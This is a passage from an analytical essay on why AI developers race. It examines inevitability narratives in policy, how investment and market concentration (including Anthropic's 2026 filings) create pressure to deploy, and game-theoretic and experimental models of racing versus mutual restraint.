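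Fisher and Severini conclude that historians and philosophers should have more say in AI forecasts. That is reasonable for forecasts decades ahead, but for the next two or three years, measurements of what AI systems can do are probably a better guide than any theory of history.

Governments can also commit themselves to a vision of the future. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, calls a vision of a desirable future a "sociotechnical imaginary" when a group shares it, performs it in public, builds it into its institutions and expects science and technology to achieve it. *The Stories We Govern By* cites research on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. Although all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, they still had much to decide. They described different national futures and set off on different paths.

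In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compare one manifesto-like text from each of the three groups mentioned earlier: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for people who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen for accelerationists, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critical scholars. They compare the futures hoped for or feared in each text, the expected winners and losers, the view of science, and the beliefs about how much people can change the outcome. They find determinism in all three, but in different forms. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments agree on an "off switch". Andreessen expects abundance if governments keep out of the way. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities organise against that.

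"Determinism" describes these views only loosely. Someone who predicts disaster unless governments act is asking them to make a choice, and DAIR says explicitly that people may refuse to build a system. But each of the three texts presents its own remedy as the only one that can change the outcome, which leaves little room for modest or mixed policies. It is uncertain how well each text represents its movement, since Oldenburg and Papyshev chose prominent examples and offer only a snapshot.

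### What senators took from the industry

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for such beliefs among people who write laws. An episode that Winner described in 1980 partly inspired the study. University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that suited large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. A farm workers' organisation sued, objecting that public money had benefited a few private interests. Many people dismissed the critics as "antitechnology", and their complaint never received serious consideration.

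Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of their testimony into recurring themes. Industry witnesses were the largest group. Leach counts them as ten of sixteen participants, but the description of the sample lists 21 witnesses.

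Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed the beliefs that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies serve the nation by building it. Senators sometimes dropped the industry's qualifications. Sam Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, named curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

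Blumenthal also said that he did not expect a pause in AI development, because companies were in a gold rush with little law enforcement. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think that legislation would not slow AI or meaningfully shape it. That goes further than the remark, which was a forecast about companies under weak regulation. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to have a licence, which suggests that he thought the technology could be controlled.

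The order of the hearings also makes it less clear that senators learned their language from witnesses. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, and both were probably repeating a common phrase.

Studies of discourse in general can show who said what, which claims recur and which options nobody mentions, but they cannot show on their own that the words changed a decision. A senator may repeat an industry claim because a witness was persuasive, because the claim supports a policy the senator already wanted, or because it is true. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts by AI executives and found a wide range of views, which became more polarised after the release of ChatGPT. It deliberately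 makes no claim about how those texts affected society. Oldenburg and Papyshev also leave open how ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. Successive drafts of a bill, or an experiment in which only some participants hear that AI is inevitable, would be better evidence of influence.

*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts by prominent commentators on technology, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. It argues that confident talk of imminent change makes democratic procedure look too slow, and so favours experts and companies that claim to know what to do. This is plausible, since emergencies tend to strengthen whoever is ready to act. The paper also concludes that commentators were overstating the speed of progress, partly on the grounds that GPT-4 was poor at arithmetic and similar tasks. Later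 systems have overcome many of those weaknesses, so some of the urgency was justified, and legislatures still have to find a way to decide in time.

Predictions can also provoke people into preventing them. MIRI publishes its forecast of catastrophe in the hope that people will prevent it. Parents in New York had heard for years that AI in schools was unavoidable, and many campaigned against it anyway. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* describes others who have defied claims of inevitability. Such claims may well discourage opposition on balance, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

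### AI as normal technology

A person can reject determinism without wanting to refuse AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, and think it is a mistake to treat it as a separate species with a will of its own.

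The essay distinguishes between invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, which are based on the essay, use programming as an example. Researchers invent large language models, companies build them into code editors, and individuals start to make simple apps with them. Later, people may change their habits so much that everyone has highly personalised software. A breakthrough at the first stage does not by itself lead to the last, because companies still have to develop products and organisations have to change how they work.

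This explains why adoption is slow better than it explains the direction AI takes. A hospital might take ten years to adopt a system because it has to retrain staff and sort out liability, without anyone having chosen the delay, and still adopt it in the end. Barnett and colleagues could agree with that. In later work with Unger, Narayanan argues more clearly that developers can choose where AI goes, and not only wait for society to catch up.

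Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended and qualified their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they announced a book for 2027. They also warned that readers who had come round to their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood it, since the thesis did not depend on one model's performance.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic argument but thought that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. They said that the economic and safety questions need separate arguments. Slow adoption delays AI's effect on jobs, but it does not protect against criminals, who can misuse a new capability without waiting for any organisation to change. They want governments to build resilience, meaning defences spread across society, and they regard restrictions on what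 companies may release as burdensome and easy to get round.

Narayanan (2026) made their most important qualification in July, telling a machine-learning conference in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan took that possibility seriously but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a non-profit called STABL, which will study both recursive self-improvement and the obstacles that slow AI's effects. They say determinists take AI's power seriously but ignore those obstacles, while they themselves take both seriously.

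The qualification is honest, but it also makes the theory easier to challenge. Many determinists believe that AI will soon speed up its own development, and if they are right, Narayanan's framework may stop applying when the stakes are highest.

Other critics object to the word "normal". *ai is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects do not make AI similar to earlier technologies, and warns that adversaries will use it to attack. Watters (2026), a critic of AI in education, rejects the label from the opposite direction in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Everyday use so far fits the label fairly well. Lee Vinsel, in a talk to historians titled *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), describes how people have adopted generative AI as so ordinary that it is boring.

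### Whether other choices would have lasted

A determinist can accept all this history and still disagree about what it proves. People did choose the safety bicycle, but another choice might not have survived. The high-wheeler disappeared from ordinary use even among the sort of young men who had loved it. Once air tyres were winning races, racers who kept solid ones lost. Different railway gauges lasted for decades, but a determinist can say they lasted because a few inches made little difference to how well a railway ran.

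On this view, people can choose freely between designs that perform about equally, but a design that puts its users at a serious disadvantage lasts only while something protects them. The bicycle study cannot refute this, because it covers only one market and one outcome. It is also compatible with Dafoe's point that local choices can persist for years even if competition removes them over centuries.

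But people also write the rules of a competition. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure broke the one-hour distance record on a recumbent, a bicycle the rider pedals lying back. The sport's governing body barred recumbents from its races the following year, so manufacturers had much less reason to improve them. Upright bicycles might have prevailed anyway, since they are easier to see in traffic and easier to ride uphill, but after the ban the races could no longer show which design was faster.

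Open and closed AI models have both survived several years of intense competition, which suggests that developers have a real choice between them, at least for now. Tools that assist workers find it harder to compete wherever an agent can do the whole job more cheaply and only the output counts. Funders also put pressure on AI companies, and what they ask for in return for their money affects which designs get built at all.

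## The case that investors and market structure create the pressure

Political economists attribute the rush to deploy AI to how companies finance it and to the few firms that own the computers it runs on. On this view, the pressure is real but not inevitable, because investors and governments made those arrangements and could change them. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money", and that regulation can change which uses are profitable.

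The AI Now Institute's version of the argument, in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), begins around 2012, when it became clear that AI models improved substantially if developers simply used more data and computing power. The big technology companies already had more of both than anyone else, so a "bigger-is-better" approach suited them, and they hired the researchers who could pursue it. The complete text, the *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (AI Now Institute, 2025), describes this pursuit of scale as a choice that left a handful of companies in control of the market.

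Brennan and colleagues think that talk of AGI sustains investment, because investors who believe AGI is a year or two away will keep paying for data centres. They think it also gives officials who believe some company is bound to build AGI an excuse not to regulate. They add that people who warn of human extinction help the industry by making its products sound all-powerful. That charge is harder to support. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the warning appeared in a list of risk factors, which companies write partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it is weak evidence that fear of AI attracts investors.

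### From spending promises to early release

A developer has to reserve chips, buildings and electricity long before it knows what its next model will earn. Anthropic disclosed its spending commitments on 2 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. They came to about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

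Of the $895.4 billion, $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is slightly more than Anthropic would take in over a year if its sales stopped growing. The company owes this money whether or not it has a new model to sell, and it earns nothing from a new model while spending three more months testing it.

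Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, down from 144 per cent in the quarter before. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, which turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under multi-year contracts. It therefore has good reason to sign long contracts, but each one makes slowing down more expensive later. Anthropic also lost about $600 million of revenue growth to price cuts and discounts, which Nolan thinks may reflect pressure from cheaper rivals. The net loss of $23.3 billion attracted more attention, but it is a poor measure of the pressure because most of it was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

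These accounts show a motive for early release, but not that Anthropic released anything early, and some of the details suggest it didn't. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what it must spend on its commitments in the next year.

Shareholders also can't easily remove managers who decide to slow down. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Investors have more influence before they invest, and a company with Anthropic's commitments may have to raise more money. Its competitors are raising money too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure.

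As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic is also telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it will not slow down unilaterally. If he is right, the founders fear their competitors as well as their shareholders. Karpf accepts that Amodei sincerely cares about safety but thinks his commercial ambitions come first, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

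Borrowing adds a firmer deadline, because a company must repay a bond on a fixed date however well its AI products sell, while shareholders can wait for a return. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) examined this borrowing by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hyperscalers' total exposure had passed $4 trillion, counting existing debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular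 and opaque".

Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is "circular" because Amazon sells computing to Anthropic and also owns part of it. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock. The stock carries no votes, but Amazon profits from Anthropic's growth as both a supplier and an owner.

The Bank was worried about the financial system, not about whether anyone tests AI properly. Most hyperscalers also earn large profits from advertising, shopping or ordinary software, so they can wait longer than a lab that sells only AI.

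### AI features that users did not request

A company that has built too many AI data centres cannot easily put them to other uses, because the chips produce far more heat than ordinary servers and need specialised buildings. Brennan and colleagues argue in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), the AI Now Institute's chapter on markets, that such a company would rather create demand than accept a huge loss. It can do so quickly if it already owns software that millions of people use. Google put its Gemini model into its search engine, and Microsoft has pushed its Copilot assistant into office software. Brennan and colleagues also describe cloud companies that move business customers to new AI features automatically and then raise the price.

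In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft over a similar practice. It alleged that Microsoft had told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, without mentioning that they could keep the old price by choosing a plan that excluded Copilot. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

Such features also give executives usage figures to report to investors. In July 2025 Google said that more than two billion people a month used AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, a count that includes people who were looking for an ordinary list of links.

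Microsoft and Google can add unwanted features because their customers find it hard to leave. A firm with 20 years of documents in Word will probably put up with a button it dislikes. So a lack of competition helps explain these features, whereas AI laboratories hurry because they have too many close rivals. A government would need different policies to deal with each problem.

Many customers do want AI, however. In 2025 Brennan and colleagues wrote that no profitable uses existed or were "even on the horizon". Within about a year, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier. Axios attributes Anthropic's lead to an early focus on business customers, who generally choose what they buy. The political economists' account of financing does not depend on AI being useless, but their claim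 that companies are forcing AI on an unwilling public now applies to a smaller part of the market.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Few AI laboratories own enough computers to train their best models, so they rent them from cloud companies that may also be their investors and competitors. Microsoft gave OpenAI computing at a fraction of the usual price, and in return OpenAI promised to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud. Under the terms the AI Now Institute describes for 2025, Microsoft was also to receive 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue and a share of its future profits, capped at $92 billion. Anthropic made arrangements with Google and Amazon, and the French company Mistral made one with Microsoft.

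A cloud company gains from almost any outcome. It controls the supply when computing is scarce, and it can serve models at lower cost and sell more when they become more efficient. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's at a fraction of the computing cost, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that cheaper AI would make its use "skyrocket". A cloud company therefore wants customers to use more AI, whichever laboratory made it.

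Fernando van der Vlist, Anne Helmond and Fabian Ferrari examined this dependence in *Big AI*, a peer-reviewed article in *Big Data & Society* in 2024. They traced the partnerships, acquisitions and investments of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and reviewed the AI products on their cloud platforms. Besides renting out computers, the three companies provide models, tools for building applications, and marketplaces where other firms sell theirs. A business can therefore switch models and remain a customer of the same cloud. The article maps who relies on whom, but it doesn't show a cloud company telling a laboratory to release something sooner.

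These markets are less concentrated than such accounts suggest when measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists often use. The index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, puts the score for cloud computing at 1,410, with three companies holding 63 per cent of the market. The score for frontier models is about 1,150 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, where the largest supplier has 19 per cent. Both scores are below 1,800, the level above which American regulators call a market highly concentrated.

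OpenRouter probably makes the market for models look more open than it is, because it attracts developers who want to switch between models. The index also treats firms as separate even when one owns part of another, so it would give Amazon and Anthropic separate market shares, although Amazon profits when Anthropic does. There is much less choice further up the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all the advanced ones.

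### Subsidies and talk of national competition

Governments add to the pressure by subsidising data centres. In 2019 Indiana exempted them from sales tax on equipment and electricity for up to 50 years, while households there pay 7 per cent sales tax on their electricity. A data centre that uses 1,000 megawatts would spend about $493 million a year on electricity, so the state would give up more than $1.7 billion over 50 years. The AI Now Institute argues that companies obtain such terms by playing states and towns against one another, though many local voters have since turned against data centres. Subsidies make it cheaper to build data centres before there is demand for them, which leaves companies with more capacity to fill.

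Companies often justify this support by pointing to China. The AI Now Institute finds that since the mid-2010s the industry has used the idea of an AI arms race to oppose a federal data-protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. More recently it has used the idea to ask for investment, energy and land. *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech* (Tacheva, Appedu and Wright, 2024) finds a similar pattern in a study of more than 1,200 pieces of writing about AI, in which the "someone else" who will build AI is usually an enemy nation.

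Suppliers can sell to several sides of such a contest. Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to produce its own systems, which it would normally do with Nvidia's chips. The European Commission has since announced a €20 billion plan for computing centres with about 100,000 chips each. Laboratories that worry about safety also appeal to this contest. Anthropic has urged Washington to tighten controls on chips so that the United States can "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. It says this lead would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

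### Whether more competitors means more haste

Breaking up the largest companies, which campaigners who dislike concentrated power often want governments to do, could speed up the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to reach AGI first but has less left to prevent a disaster. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed and the risk rises.

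The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also has a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. This is presumably because a firm that drops out still faces the danger its rivals create. Below that number, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Mergers reduce the number of firms, so in some circumstances they make people better off.

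Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar result from a model in which each new laboratory brings its own computers. Two racing laboratories put 11 per cent of their computing into making AI models more capable, three put in 50 per cent, and four put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, so the direction matters more than the figures. The direction also depends on assuming that laboratories share a fixed total of danger. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead, laboratories beyond the third need not make the others race harder, though the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

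Political economists reasonably reply that a government can reduce the power of cloud companies without creating more laboratories. It could forbid Amazon and Google to own shares in the laboratories they supply, so that they would no longer profit from each laboratory's growth as both suppliers and shareholders. But the laboratories might then have to pay more for computing or borrow more, which could bring back some of the pressure.

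A government could also make winning less valuable. In Gan's model, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves the odds of getting it. If the prize falls from half of the industry's final value to a quarter, the three laboratories cut the share of computing they devote to research from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. Heavy taxes on exceptional profits, or rules that force a winner to license its technology, might reduce the prize. This result supports the claim that money drives the race and suggests that the size of the reward matters as well as the number of firms pursuing it.

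Merging laboratories has drawbacks that these models leave out. The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies are already trying to become too big to fail, and a merged company would have even more influence over the officials meant to supervise it. It could slow down without losing to an American rival, but nobody could make it do so. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list other options that may help, including rules on resources, binding commitments, and a cautious public developer that enters the race.

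Both models are also about developing very powerful AI, not selling today's products, and Gan leaves out what laboratories earn from customers. The results therefore give no reason to protect Microsoft from competition in office software, where more rivals would make it easier for people to avoid an assistant they do not want.

### States that race without investors

Governments have also raced without pressure from private investors, as they did to build the first atomic bombs. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration put a billion dollars of public money into the Strategic Computing Initiative because it wanted new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate AI. Private opportunity was part of the appeal, but no stock-market boom forced the government to invest.

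Current US policy does not simply follow the industry's wishes either. Controls on chip exports have closed a huge market to American companies, and Nvidia and Oracle have objected strongly. China would also remain a competitor even if American investors lost interest. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models that *Artificial Intelligence* counts for 2025, and American organisations released 68.

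Political economists can answer that states now compete largely through private companies and have come to depend on their success. The Strategic Computing Initiative failed to meet its own goals, and the government could end it with little effect on anyone's savings. By 2025 seven technology companies made up more than 30 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, partly because of the AI boom. A president who slowed AI development today would risk lowering stock prices as well as losing ground to China.

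That reply explains why private finance makes a national race harder to stop, but it doesn't show that the race would end without private finance. An army that fears a rival's AI will want its own, whoever pays for it. Changing how companies raise money could relieve much of the pressure to sell AI quickly, but the US and Chinese governments would still have their own reasons to build stronger systems.

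## The case that rivals race only because they cannot agree

The game theorists argue that developers race because none can safely slow down alone, even if all would prefer a slower pace. Gan's model suggests how much they might gain from agreeing to slow down together. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the shared limit on research that best serves their own joint interests, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit.

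### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether an agreement could hold depends on what each side would do if it were certain the other was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs below to represent the views of people who favour racing. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

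| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Inspectors alone cannot solve this problem, because A would still do better by racing if it knew that B was holding back. Somebody must also penalise racing, or the two sides must be able to retaliate later.

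The stag hunt takes its name from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI is closer to this game:

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by holding back if B holds back, but still does better by racing if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither side can gain by changing course alone. A side that would like to hold back needs only good evidence that the other will too, so trust and verification are enough. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will.

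Which game best describes competition over AI depends largely on how the danger compares with the reward for winning. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, summarises a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who start from a prisoner's dilemma between two developers. They find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first.

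### A race in which each team chooses once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing.

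A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between the two teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because it replaces a rival's victory with its own. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous, which matters in the one case in *n* when it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance:

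*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams had half as much enmity, they would both choose complete safety. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more in deciding the winner and teams gain less by reducing safety.

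*Racing to the precipice* also finds, to its authors' surprise, that information can increase the danger. If each team learns its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c* / (*ne* − *e* + 1). With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. The stronger team wins, and since its capability averages two thirds, its safety level averages one third. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

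If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. If it were any more cautious, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to overtake. Two teams that know they are evenly matched therefore take no precautions. The average lead in this example is one third, so the chance of disaster is again 67 per cent. The extra danger in this example thus comes from teams learning their own capability, and publishing everyone's capability adds nothing to it on average.

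EA Forum's *AI race* points out that the model could apply to any technology where the first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and developers can go faster by relaxing their precautions. The model's main limitation is that each team chooses a safety level only once, whereas real developers can watch one another and change course.

### A race in which firms can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms do that. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents how much capability safety researchers and institutions are prepared for, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms face a risk of disaster that tends to grow with the distance, and a disaster permanently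 ends both firms' profits. When both firms are at the threshold, they can avoid danger by advancing at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises, and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's capability grows faster by 1 − *g*, and its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). The outcome depends on how this gain compares with the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises the danger of racing on from the threshold:

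| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

When the hazard is low, both firms do better if they both race than if they both pace, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. When it is very high, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

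Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so both firms would be better off pacing. But if the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens, it values continuing to race at 0.345 times its initial rate of profit, and waiting for the rival to catch up at 0.340. The leader would lose only about 1.5 per cent by waiting, but that loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

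Between the cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the firms are more patient about profits, or the danger is greater. But the firms have to start early enough. If capability is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up sacrifices too much growth, and the firms keep racing.

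Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide a new model until they deploy it. A firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to the delay before deployment multiplied by 1 − *g*. If *g* is one half, a six-month delay gives it a lead worth three months of work at full speed. The length of the delay matters when the hazard is between the two cutoffs, where pacing is generally possible only if the delay is short enough. Below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible whatever the delay, while above the upper one it is always possible. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

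This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but the teams in their model can use information only to judge how much safety they must give up to win, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to decide when to retaliate. Proof that a rival is keeping to an agreed speed could therefore support restraint, while a public ranking of who is ahead could encourage laggards to take more risks.

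Gan considers the extreme case in which every laboratory publishes all its research immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and in the model the laboratories slow down to the pace they would have agreed on. Real open releases come late and leave things out, so they would have a weaker effect.

### When a shared danger deters nobody

Tan is more pessimistic about a race that has already begun. A state that deploys first has some chance of winning an enormous prize and some chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone. If it waits, its rival deploys instead, and the state faces the same chance of ruin with no prize, so the risk of ruin does not affect its choice. Tan concludes that a bigger potential catastrophe would not make anyone wait, and that even a serious accident would not deter the survivors. Tan proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing the winner's prize.

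The danger cancels out only if waiting does nothing to reduce it. Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate anyway, which is the replacement argument in mathematical form. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger to both firms, because the danger depends on how far the leader has gone. A laboratory two years ahead is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case, while one with an equally reckless rival a week behind is closer to Tan's.

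### What people did in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each participant ran an imaginary company and played against one other person.

In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. A safe choice earned 1 unit if the rival was also safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe choice earned 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players did not know when it would end. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

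Unsafe choices exposed the winner, or both players in a tie, to a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. A player who was always unsafe faced the maximum risk, *p*, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

If both players are always safe, they tie, and each expects 59 units: half the prize plus 9 from the rounds. If both are always unsafe, each expects (1 − *p*) × 68, where 1 − *p* is the chance of avoiding a setback and 68 is half the prize plus 18 from the rounds. If only one is always unsafe and the other is always safe, the unsafe player wins the whole prize and expects (1 − *p*) × 121.6, while the safe player gets 5.4.

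| Maximum risk *p* | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When *p* is between about 13 and 51 per cent, the choice between always being safe and always being unsafe is a prisoner's dilemma, because both players do better if both are safe, but each gains by being unsafe against a safe rival. Between about 51 and 92 per cent it is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice. Above that, a player does better by being safe even against an unsafe rival. By this calculation, none of the three groups faced a prisoner's dilemma. At 10 per cent, the players did slightly better if both were unsafe, and at 60 and 90 per cent they were in a stag hunt.

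The temptation to cheat returns, however, because players could change their choice every round. Against someone who is always safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with *p* at 90 per cent, that choice carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and the cheat can expect about 99 units instead of 59. Always being safe is therefore never a stable strategy.

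Fernández Domingos and Han compared it with three others: always being unsafe, starting safe and then copying the rival's last move, and starting unsafe and then copying. At 90 per cent, the only stable strategy was to start safe and then copy the rival, which lets a player catch up after being cheated. At 10 and 60 per cent, only strategies that began with an unsafe choice were stable.

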